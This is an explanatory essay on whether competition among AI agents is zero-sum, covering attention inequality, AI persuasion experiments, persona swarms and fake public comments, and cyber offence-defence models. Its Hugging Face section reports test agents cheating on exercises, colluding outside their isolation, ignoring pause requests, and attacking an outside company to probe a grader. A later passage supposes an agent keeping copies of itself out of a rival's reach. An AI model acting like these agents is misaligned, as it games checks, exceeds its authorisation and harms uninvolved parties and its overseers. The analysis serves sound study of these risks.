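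Attention on Moltbook is very unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that 10% of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Votes were even more concentrated, with the top 10% of posts getting 97% of them, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Agents that joined early got a disproportionate share of attention. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) attributes the inequality partly to vote counts and lists of trending posts, which direct more attention to whatever is already popular. These features have the same effect on sites for people, but agents respond so quickly that an advantage that would take people months to build can develop in days.

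It is less clear that the agents were competing for status in any sense that mattered to them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether their posts are really social or only imitate social behaviour. Many posts also followed templates, which may mean the accounts were running simple scripts.

### Is agents' attention scarce?

Unequal attention doesn't show that attention is scarce. If a site puts the same ten posts at the top of everyone's page, those posts will get most of the votes even if every reader has time for thousands more.

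Agents' attention is limited mainly by cost. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of Moltbook's 1.5 million posts would need 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. An agent's owner could split the reading among many copies and finish within a day. If this cost $300 in computing time, one owner might think it worthwhile, but doing it for all 2.8 million agents would cost $840 million. Unlike human attention, agents' attention can grow whenever someone is willing to pay for it, so one writer's gain need not be another's loss. Writers still compete for space in the limited amount of text an agent can consider at once.

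Some writing may influence AI systems even if no person reads it. Visokay and colleagues point out that developers train language models on the public web, so the style and conventions of today's AI text can shape later models. Anyone who wanted to influence those models would have a reason to publish in bulk, and others would have to pay to store and filter the pages.

Agents could also help people use their limited hours better. If an agent sorted the articles, the reader with one hour could spend it reading six good ones instead of searching, however many bad ones there were. Publishers would then compete to please the agent, whose preferences might differ from the reader's. El and Zou point out that when an AI assistant does the shopping, a simulated customer is a perfect substitute for the real one. Sellers could train their models against copies of the assistant to find the claims most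 likely to persuade it.

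## Are political contests zero-sum?

A parliament has the same number of seats however hard the parties campaign, and vote shares add up to 100%. An election is therefore zero-sum for parties that want only seats or vote share, if we ignore what they spend on campaigning. When there are three or more parties, some can still form alliances, as when two smaller parties form a government that excludes the largest.

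The total value of policy depends on who wins. Suppose a river town elects a mayor. One candidate wants to spend $2 million on a flood wall that would prevent $5 million of damage, and the other wants to spend it on a stadium that residents value at $1 million. Exactly one candidate will win, but residents gain a net $3 million if the first wins and lose a net $1 million if the second does.

Parties that disagree about policy usually share some interests. Suppose two parties on the town council both want the wall, which costs $2 million and would save each party's voters $2.5 million, but each wants the other's voters to pay for it. If one side pays the full cost, its voters gain $0.5 million and the other side's voters gain $2.5 million. Kalai and Kalai's method splits these gains into a shared part of $1.5 million for each side and an opposed part of $1 million, which the paying side loses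 and the other side gains. If both refuse to pay, there is no wall and neither side gains anything.

### What campaigning does to voters

Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and 500 support each of two candidates. Each candidate spends $10,000 on a campaign that wins over a tenth of the other's supporters. Fifty people switch in each direction, so the race is still tied after $20,000 of spending. But neither candidate can safely stop, because one who stopped alone would lose 550 to 450.

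The campaigns may still have helped or harmed the voters. If the 100 people switched because they learned what the candidates would do, each now votes for the candidate who suits them better. If they switched because of false claims, some now vote against their own interests.

### Evidence from television

American television stations sell political advertising by media market, an area of several counties around a large city. Neighbouring counties can belong to different markets, so their residents see different numbers of ads. Campaigns have little reason to plan around these border counties, which hold only about 5% of the markets' population. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) uses these differences in advertising to study the US presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012.

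The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but a difference in advertising between the candidates did affect their vote shares. When the average citizen saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares changed by about half a percentage point. In a state with 5 million voters, that is 25,000 votes, enough to decide only a close race.

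Much of the effect came from changes in who voted. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered party supporters who lived near each other but on opposite sides of a market boundary. They found that supporters were relatively more likely to vote where their party had the advantage in ads. In Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, Spenkuch said that campaigns use the ads to get their own supporters "off the couch and to the polls". Since total turnout barely changed, the ads presumably kept some of the other side's supporters at home.

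Each additional ad also seemed to count about as much as the last. If so, the effect depends on a candidate's lead in advertising, and equal amounts cancel out whether each side buys a thousand ads or half a million. Candidates and their supporters aired more than 1.1 million ads before the 2012 election. They also have to keep buying ads because the effect on opinions fades. In a randomised trial in Texas that Spenkuch and Toniatti describe, the effect had almost disappeared within two weeks.

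We can't tell from the vote counts whether the ads helped people choose well, and theory gives no general answer. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite one model in which competition between persuaders can increase or reduce the information voters get, and another in which a ban on campaign advertising can make even perfectly rational voters better off.

### Persuasion by AI

Unlike a television ad, an AI agent can answer each voter's objections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

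People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate changed their views the most. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. However, according to *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and real voters might close the chat window.

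*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it information about the person it was talking to added less than 1 point. In another test, a model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

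Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a non-political subject.

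| Persuader | Preparation | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
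| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

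False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. Participants in another experiment could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But in the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The effects on opinions lasted only a little better. Five to ten months after the policy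 conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In some experiments, AI conversations were not clearly more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Both studies used older models than the 2026 study, and the instructions also differed, so it is hard to say why the results conflict.

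### When both sides have persuasive AI

In all these experiments, each participant heard from only one persuader about an issue. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots supporting each candidate, but no participant talked to both. A campaign therefore can't infer from a one-sided effect of 13 points how much it would gain against an opponent with the same technology.

If opposing effects added up, a voter who heard one AI and then an AI arguing the other side would end up where they started. An AI would have a net effect of about 5 points against an elite debater and 13 points against no opponent. A campaign would then have a strong reason to adopt AI as soon as its rival did, even though the two AIs' effects would cancel out.

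Opposing effects may not simply add up. Nobody exposed false claims in these conversations, but a rival would have a reason to, so honest persuasion might do better in a two-sided contest. But a voter who can't tell which of two fluent systems is lying might stop listening to both. Competition for votes increased disinformation in El and Zou's simulation, but the simulated voters couldn't look anything up.

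The contest would also take up voters' time. The policy conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. If two campaigns each held five conversations of that length with each of a million voters, the voters would spend about 2.3 million hours in them. The time could be well spent if they learned something, but most of the effect on their opinions might be gone within months.

### Swarms of artificial personas

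When an AI argues openly for a candidate, people can at least see that it is trying to persuade them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are more worried about groups of AI-controlled accounts that pose as independent people. Accounts in such a swarm keep their own identities and memories, and vary what they write while working towards a common goal. They adapt to people's responses, can spread across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted similar messages at similar times.

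A swarm can create the appearance of agreement. If each of nine neighbours has an independent 60% chance of being right about a local question, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If one operator runs all nine accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion, and weaker if the operator is lying. A reader who treats it as nine independent opinions will trust it too much.

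When a swarm of fake accounts wins votes for one party, another party loses them, but all parties suffer from the loss of trust. Once people learn that many accounts are fake, they may start to doubt real ones, including those of the party that ran the swarm. If the rival party responds with its own swarm, it may win the votes back while distrust grows. The contest is then negative-sum for the two parties and for everyone who uses the same sites. People may also leave public discussion, particularly if a swarm harasses them, or have to prove that they aren't bots.

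Some attackers may have goals other than winning votes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some may even welcome exposure, because news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as the manipulation itself. A foreign government that wanted to weaken a rival country, for example, could gain while every party there lost.

Honest campaigners can't simply offset this with their own swarms, because impersonating people would be dishonest and social media often rewards outrage and fear more than careful argument.

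Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Distrust could push people towards professional journalism or smaller communities, which might limit the damage. One tactic already seems to be in use. A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

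### Why the effects may be smaller

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. The large effects some had predicted for 2024 did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their reasons include the difficulty of reaching the right audience, the limited benefit of tailoring messages, and the strong social and personal factors that shape how people vote.

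An earlier influence campaign supports their view. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues discuss this case, but attribute the result partly to the cost and slowness of an operation run by people.

Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and it moves each of them by 3 points, the average shift across the electorate is only 0.15 points, and that shift shrinks before election day. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* also notes that participants in the large UK experiments were paid. A campaign would have to find people willing to discuss policy with its chatbot without pay.

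The 2024 elections took place before companies released most of the models in the 2026 study, so they are weak evidence about what current AI could do. Even with better models, a campaign still has to attract an audience, which is a serious obstacle. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots have much less trouble reaching people, because hundreds of millions already talk to those chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

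### Lobbying and mass comments

Interest groups also compete to influence officials directly. Suppose a firm seeks a subsidy of $10 million, paid for by 2 million taxpayers at $5 each. The subsidy is a transfer, so it is zero-sum between the firm and the taxpayers. If the firm spends $1 million on lobbying to win it, the firm gains $9 million net and the taxpayers lose $10 million. The $1 million difference pays for work that could have gone into something useful.

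The firm has an advantage because its gain is concentrated. A taxpayer wouldn't spend an evening writing to an official to save $5, but might have an agent write the letter for a few cents. Cheap agents could therefore help large groups of people who each have little at stake. They could also help the firm send letters in people's names without their consent.

A campaign in southern California may have used AI to send comments in people's names without their knowledge. In June 2025, the region's air quality agency voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. The agency usually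 received only a handful of comments on an item. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision, but nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick advertises tools that write individual letters instead of copies of one form letter, but it did not answer the newspaper's questions. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake.

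The vote could leave the region as a whole better or worse off, not just shift benefits from one group to another. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma, while opponents objected to the cost for households. Thousands of unreliable comments made it harder for the board to judge whether the benefits outweighed the cost.

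CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents' Identities* (2026) describes allegations that another campaign aimed at air regulators used people's names without their consent. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers wanted the CiviClick comments investigated. If officials respond by ignoring all mass comments, they will also ignore people who wrote their own.

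### Unequal access

The number of agents matters most when they can pass for separate people. An official who counts letters or a voter who counts posts gives more weight to a campaign with 20,000 personas than to one with 20. Rules that link each account to a real person would remove that advantage.

When everyone knows whom the agents work for, the ratio of agents between the sides matters more than their total number. In a Tullock contest, a campaign with twice as many equally active agents as its rival has the same chance of winning whether the numbers are 20 and 10 or 20,000 and 10,000. The larger numbers only increase the campaigns' costs and the volume of messages voters have to deal with.

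Equal access to advertising can help one side more than the other. In 2007, Mexico equalised parties' access to advertising slots on radio and television. Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2017) found that AM radio ads then increased the vote shares of two parties but not of the PRI, which had once dominated the country's politics. They suggest that voters knew less about the other two parties, so they had more to learn from those parties' ads. Cheap AI persuaders might similarly help a little-known candidate more than a famous one.

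If the best persuaders are expensive, however, campaigns that already have money will have an advantage. The 2025 experiments give some reason to doubt that they will be expensive, since extra training and selection made a small free model as persuasive as GPT-4o. But larger models tended to be more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so a rich campaign could still have an edge.

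Even campaigns with equal budgets might depend on the same few AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A difference could also arise unintentionally. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries tested, despite instructions to stick to the facts. If a company's models refused to argue for one side, that side might have to rely on human speakers. Going by the 2026 results, even elite debaters would be about 5 points less persuasive per conversation than the AI on the other side.

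## Is hacking between AI agents zero-sum?

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's bank account and moves $10,000 to its owner. The company loses what the owner gains, so the transfer is zero-sum in money. But the owner also paid $1,000 for the agent's computing time, and the company spends $15,000 on investigating the theft and securing its accounts. The owner ends up $9,000 better off and the company $25,000 worse off, a combined loss of $16,000. If a thousand other companies hear of the theft and each spend $500 on extra protection, they spend another $500,000 in total, fifty times the amount stolen. Some customers may also stop making online payments that would have been safe, which hurts both them and the sellers.

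Stolen information works differently, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. If a firm's design reaches a rival, the firm loses its lead, the rival gains, and customers may get a cheaper product. But firms that expect to lose their designs will spend less on designing and more on guarding the designs they have.

An attacker can also hold data for ransom. Suppose it locks files that are worth $100,000 to their owner and nothing to anyone else, and demands $20,000 to unlock them. This is a mixed-motive situation, since both sides prefer payment to the files being lost permanently. But the owner can't be sure that the attacker will unlock the files once paid, and each payment makes attacking others more tempting.

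Some attacks transfer nothing to the attacker. Agents with conflicting instructions have sabotaged each other's programs, and an agent might attack because it fears being attacked. The damage is then a pure loss unless the attack prevents something worse.

### One repair, many users

Many attacks depend on software flaws that let outsiders do things the owner never intended. Attackers and defenders look for these flaws in much the same way, but an attacker uses a flaw, while a defender reports it to the developers, whose repair protects everyone who installs it. If a program has a million users and a repair saves each of them 10 cents in expected losses, the repair is worth $100,000, even if the search cost only $1,000.

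Whoever pays for the search gets only part of that benefit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that firms with connected systems invest too little in preventing attacks. For example, a bank might not buy a $10,000 safeguard that would save it $6,000 and its partners $20,000.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

AI agents make it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for vulnerabilities. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how increased effort by both sides affects the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. They concluded that such increases tend to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

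Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each independently find the same fraction f of them, and the defenders repair everything they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they found it and the defenders missed it, so they have 100 × f × (1 − f) usable flaws on average. The second column of the table gives the results, and the other two columns give the results if the defenders repair only some of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

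| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 80% in time | Usable if they repair half in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16.8 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |

When attackers and defenders each find 20 flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the defenders repair only 4 of the attackers' 20. When each side finds 90, the defenders repair 81 of the attackers' flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little good because the invader goes around it. Extending the wall along the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as useful.

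Even nine usable flaws may be plenty for an attacker that needs only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the defenders miss one, and the attackers have a 99% chance of finding it. But the search becomes more expensive for attackers as the defenders repair more flaws, and many attackers would run out of money before finding a usable one. To get one usable flaw on average, attackers must find 1.25 flaws if the defenders have repaired 20, 10 if they have repaired 90, and all 100 if they have repaired 99.

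### Slow repair and secrecy

If defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find in time, the number of usable flaws is 100 × f × (1 − rf), which peaks when f is 1/(2r). If r is 80%, the number peaks when each side finds 62.5 flaws, and further searching helps the defenders. If r is 50% or less, the number never falls, however thoroughly both sides search. AI that speeds up discovery could therefore continue to help attackers if people keep installing repairs at the old pace. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who delay installing it at greater risk.

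Secrecy among defenders has a similar effect. Suppose ten firms use the same program and each finds a random 20 of its 100 flaws, while ten groups of attackers do the same and pool their results. The attackers together find about 89 flaws. If the firms don't share their discoveries, each can repair only its own 20, and the attackers can use about 71 flaws against any one firm. If the firms share, the attackers can use only about 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants the flaws repaired as a single defender, which assumes that they share. Yet governments, which want their own countries' computers to be safe, are also believed to keep some flaws secret for future attacks, and anyone else who finds those flaws can use them too.

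The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, developers and their AI agents write new code all the time, so defenders gain an advantage only if they find flaws faster than developers create them.

The assumption that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently may be too favourable to attackers. If both sides use the same tools, they may find many of the same flaws. If they found exactly the same 50 and the defenders repaired them all first, attackers would have nothing left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect more overlap to favour defenders.

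### A search by 45 agents

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much overlap to expect. The company told 45 agents running Mythos Preview to look for flaws in 15 open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Each agent had its own computer and the same instructions, and all could talk on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had agents running the same model work alone on separate parts of the code.

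The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. However, Anthropic had confined the lone agents to the core directories, where each project keeps its main code, while the group could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories. When Anthropic counted only the flaws inside those directories, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per flaw.

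Cooperation may still have helped. Agents in the group built tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this approach will eventually outperform uncoordinated searching. The choice of model also mattered, since a cooperating group running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both searches. A defender who used only the solitary agents would have missed 254 of the flaws that the group found, and one who used only the group would have missed 9 of the 21 that the solitary agents found. A defender who runs the same model as the attackers may therefore not find the same flaws, because the results depend heavily on where the agents look and how they divide the work.

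The group also found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout its long run. If it had been close to finding them all, the rate should have dropped. So these projects are probably still in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where extra searching by both sides helps attackers.

### Programs that evolve to fight

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, which a single count of flaws can't show. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of arms race in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer, each trying to crash the others while it keeps running. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must keep running just to stay in the same place.

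Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write programs and repeatedly alter them, and they kept the versions that fought best. Without this process, a single program written by the model beat only 1.7% of the human-written programs on average. The researchers then evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents. For 96% of the opponents, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But a typical evolved program could beat or match only 28% of the opponents, because it had adapted too closely to the one it trained against.

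In a second experiment, each new program had to fight the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced. When they trained only against the latest winner, they often formed cycles in which each program beat one rival and lost to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced these cycles by 77%. Programs from separate runs also grew somewhat more alike in behavior, although their code remained different. This might eventually make attacks easier to predict, but the tendency was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

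Core War was close to zero-sum as Kumar and colleagues scored it, because they shared out a fixed number of points over the course of each battle among the programs that were still running. A battle between two programs had 2 points, so if one crashed the other halfway through and survived to the end, it got 1.5 and the other got 0.5. Nobody was using the simulated computer for anything else, so a crash did no harm outside the game.

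Clark, in *Import AI 440*, expects the world to look a lot like Core War, with millions of AI agents competing in areas from cybersecurity to economics. The comparison is reasonable for how agents may adapt to one another, but less so for the stakes. Crashing a hospital computer hurts patients and repairing it helps them, whereas a Core War match affects no one outside the game. Real defenders would also change their programs after losing, while the older programs in Core War stayed the same.

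### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. It meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a way to communicate (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

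Many of the agents had exercises that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from those 198. Most agents had already got the answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic grader would also check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

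The agents had little reason to compete, because one agent passing its exercise took nothing from the rest, and a trick that fooled the grader once might work for everyone. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But some agents ignored requests to pause and got in the way of others.

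It also weakened some agents' restraint. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The attack went ahead against the interests of Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests, although several agents recognised that it was probably out of bounds.

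Nobody appears to have benefited from the attack. It didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's grader didn't make the check they feared, so they could have passed with the answers they already had. SecurityBrief UK, a trade publication, reported that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace passwords and other credentials, and add controls. OpenAI delayed some training runs and had to secure its own systems, which the agents had also broken into. Both companies repaired weaknesses as a result, which may protect them later, but an authorised test could have revealed those weaknesses with much less disruption.

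METR's exact figures are less certain than they look. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to study and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also missed a small part of the communication. These limits affect the details more than the main finding, since OpenAI also reports that the agents worked together and broke into an outside company.

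### Who gains more from current models?

An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the offence-defence balance is meaningful only for specific operations between specific adversaries. The same attacking agent may get very different results against a bank with its own security team than against a dentist with an old computer.

*Offense at Scale*, published by the security company Irregular, argues that AI agents favour attackers because many defences relied on skilled attackers being scarce. A criminal who had only enough time to attack ten firms would choose rich ones, so a dentist's practice was safe because attacking it was unprofitable. Cheap agents remove this protection. Irregular adds that attackers can concentrate on the weakest point, while defenders must protect every point. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organisations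 that lag behind in security, which often install security patches late and so fall in the right-hand column of the table.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Attackers can choose whom to strike and when, but they need time, they may have to get through several defences, and defenders outnumber them. AI agents make attacks faster. They can also find and repair flaws faster, but defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running reliably. For example, a hospital can't install a repair that might switch off its monitors, even if an agent writes it quickly.

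Catching attackers in the act is harder than removing flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast the search for flaws with missile defence, where a ship must stop each missile separately and probably can't fill the air with enough interceptors to block every path. If both sides fire more missiles, more hit the ship. Monitoring a network is like missile defence. If every one of 1,000 attempted break-ins faces two independent checks that each stop 90% of attempts, ten succeed. With ten times as many attempts and ten times as many checks, 100 succeed. A third check on every attempt would bring this back to ten, but the defender would then be making 15 times as many checks as at the start.

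Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion for an arms race in which both sides' AI keeps improving. Removing a dangerous function from a system protects it no matter how capable attackers become, while detection has to improve constantly to keep up. They also warn that agents sharing one AI model are a more attractive target, because an attacker who learns to exploit the model can attack every firm that relies on it. Their numbers are illustrative, so we can't use them to judge which side is ahead today.

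The Hugging Face incident gives evidence for both sides. The agents needed only days to break into two technology companies, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert it until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with AI and used its own agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that safety restrictions on the first commercial models the company tried had blocked its investigation, a problem the attackers didn't have, and advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. The attackers were also unusual, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and was paying for their computing time, whereas a criminal group would have to pay for its own agents.

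Developers of widely used software may benefit most, because they can search their code for flaws before releasing it and send one fix to every user. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the advantage across the whole system for decades, and recommends defences like this, which protect many users at once. Current models probably help attackers more than defenders when organisations are slow to install fixes.

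Anthropic's search measured how many flaws agents could find, but the outcome also depends on how quickly people repair them. The search found 266 flaws in 15 projects, or about 18 per project. If a volunteer maintainer needed a day to fix each flaw and test the fix, repairing one project would take about 18 days, and an attacker's agents could be searching the same code the whole time.

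## When would an AI agent strike first?

An agent may attack a rival that has nothing it wants, only because it expects the rival to attack. Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), analyses this danger. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot out of fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

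### How much fear leads to an attack

Schelling supposes that each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. Both sides therefore prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. But each has some probability, known to both, of attacking anyway through error or irrationality.

If the rival has a 20% chance of attacking in this way, a side that waits gets 0.7 on average and a side that attacks gets 0.4. If the chance is 60%, waiting brings 0.1 and attacking brings 0.2. The two are equal at 50%, and above that attacking is better. This threshold falls as the gain from surprise grows. If the attacker gained 0.9 from a surprise attack and the victim lost 0.9, the threshold would be 10%.

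Schelling found that if both sides calculate, their fears don't build on each other as each considers what the other thinks it is thinking. If both chances are below the threshold, neither side has a reason to attack in self-defence, and each knows this about the other, so the fear of attack adds nothing to the original danger. If one chance is above it, the threatened side attacks, and its rival, foreseeing this, attacks too, so war is certain.

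Fear builds up between people who react to each other's nervousness. Suppose two people each start with a 10% chance of shooting and add half of the chance they see in the other. Both end up at 20%, but if they add nine-tenths instead, both are certain to shoot. Schelling notes that a voting group can behave the same way, because each new sign of danger may persuade a few more members to attack. A hundred agents that decided by majority could therefore become gradually more likely to attack, even if each one calculated carefully.

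Schelling's model also shows that a side can benefit from being bad at surprise attacks. When the rival's chance of attacking is 60%, the threatened side attacks because it expects 0.2 instead of 0.1. The rival foresees this and attacks too, so both get 0. If the threatened side couldn't attack by surprise, it would do better to wait. The rival would then have no need to preempt it, and the threatened side would get 0.1. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

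Weapons that survive an attack also make surprise less useful. Schelling points out that this can make a larger arsenal safer than a smaller one, contrary to the usual advice about disarmament. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 90% of a country's missiles, and the country needs ten to retaliate effectively. With 20 missiles, it would have only two left, but with 200 it would have 20. An AI agent could get similar protection by keeping copies on machines its rival can't reach. If the surviving copies can strike back, they give the rival a reason not to attack, whereas backups in the hawk-dove game encouraged fighting because they made defeat less harmful.

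### Why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war when a deal could spare both sides the damage. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies his bargaining model to AI. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1, A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would destroy a share d of the prize. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful division can give each side what it expects from fighting and still leave d to share. If the sides are equally strong and a fight destroys 20% of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting.

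They may miss this deal if they disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.64, and no division can satisfy both. In this example, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 125%. The sides could try to correct each other's estimates, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Proving its strength can also weaken an agent's position. If it describes a flaw in its rival's server to show that it can break in, the rival gets a chance to repair the flaw.

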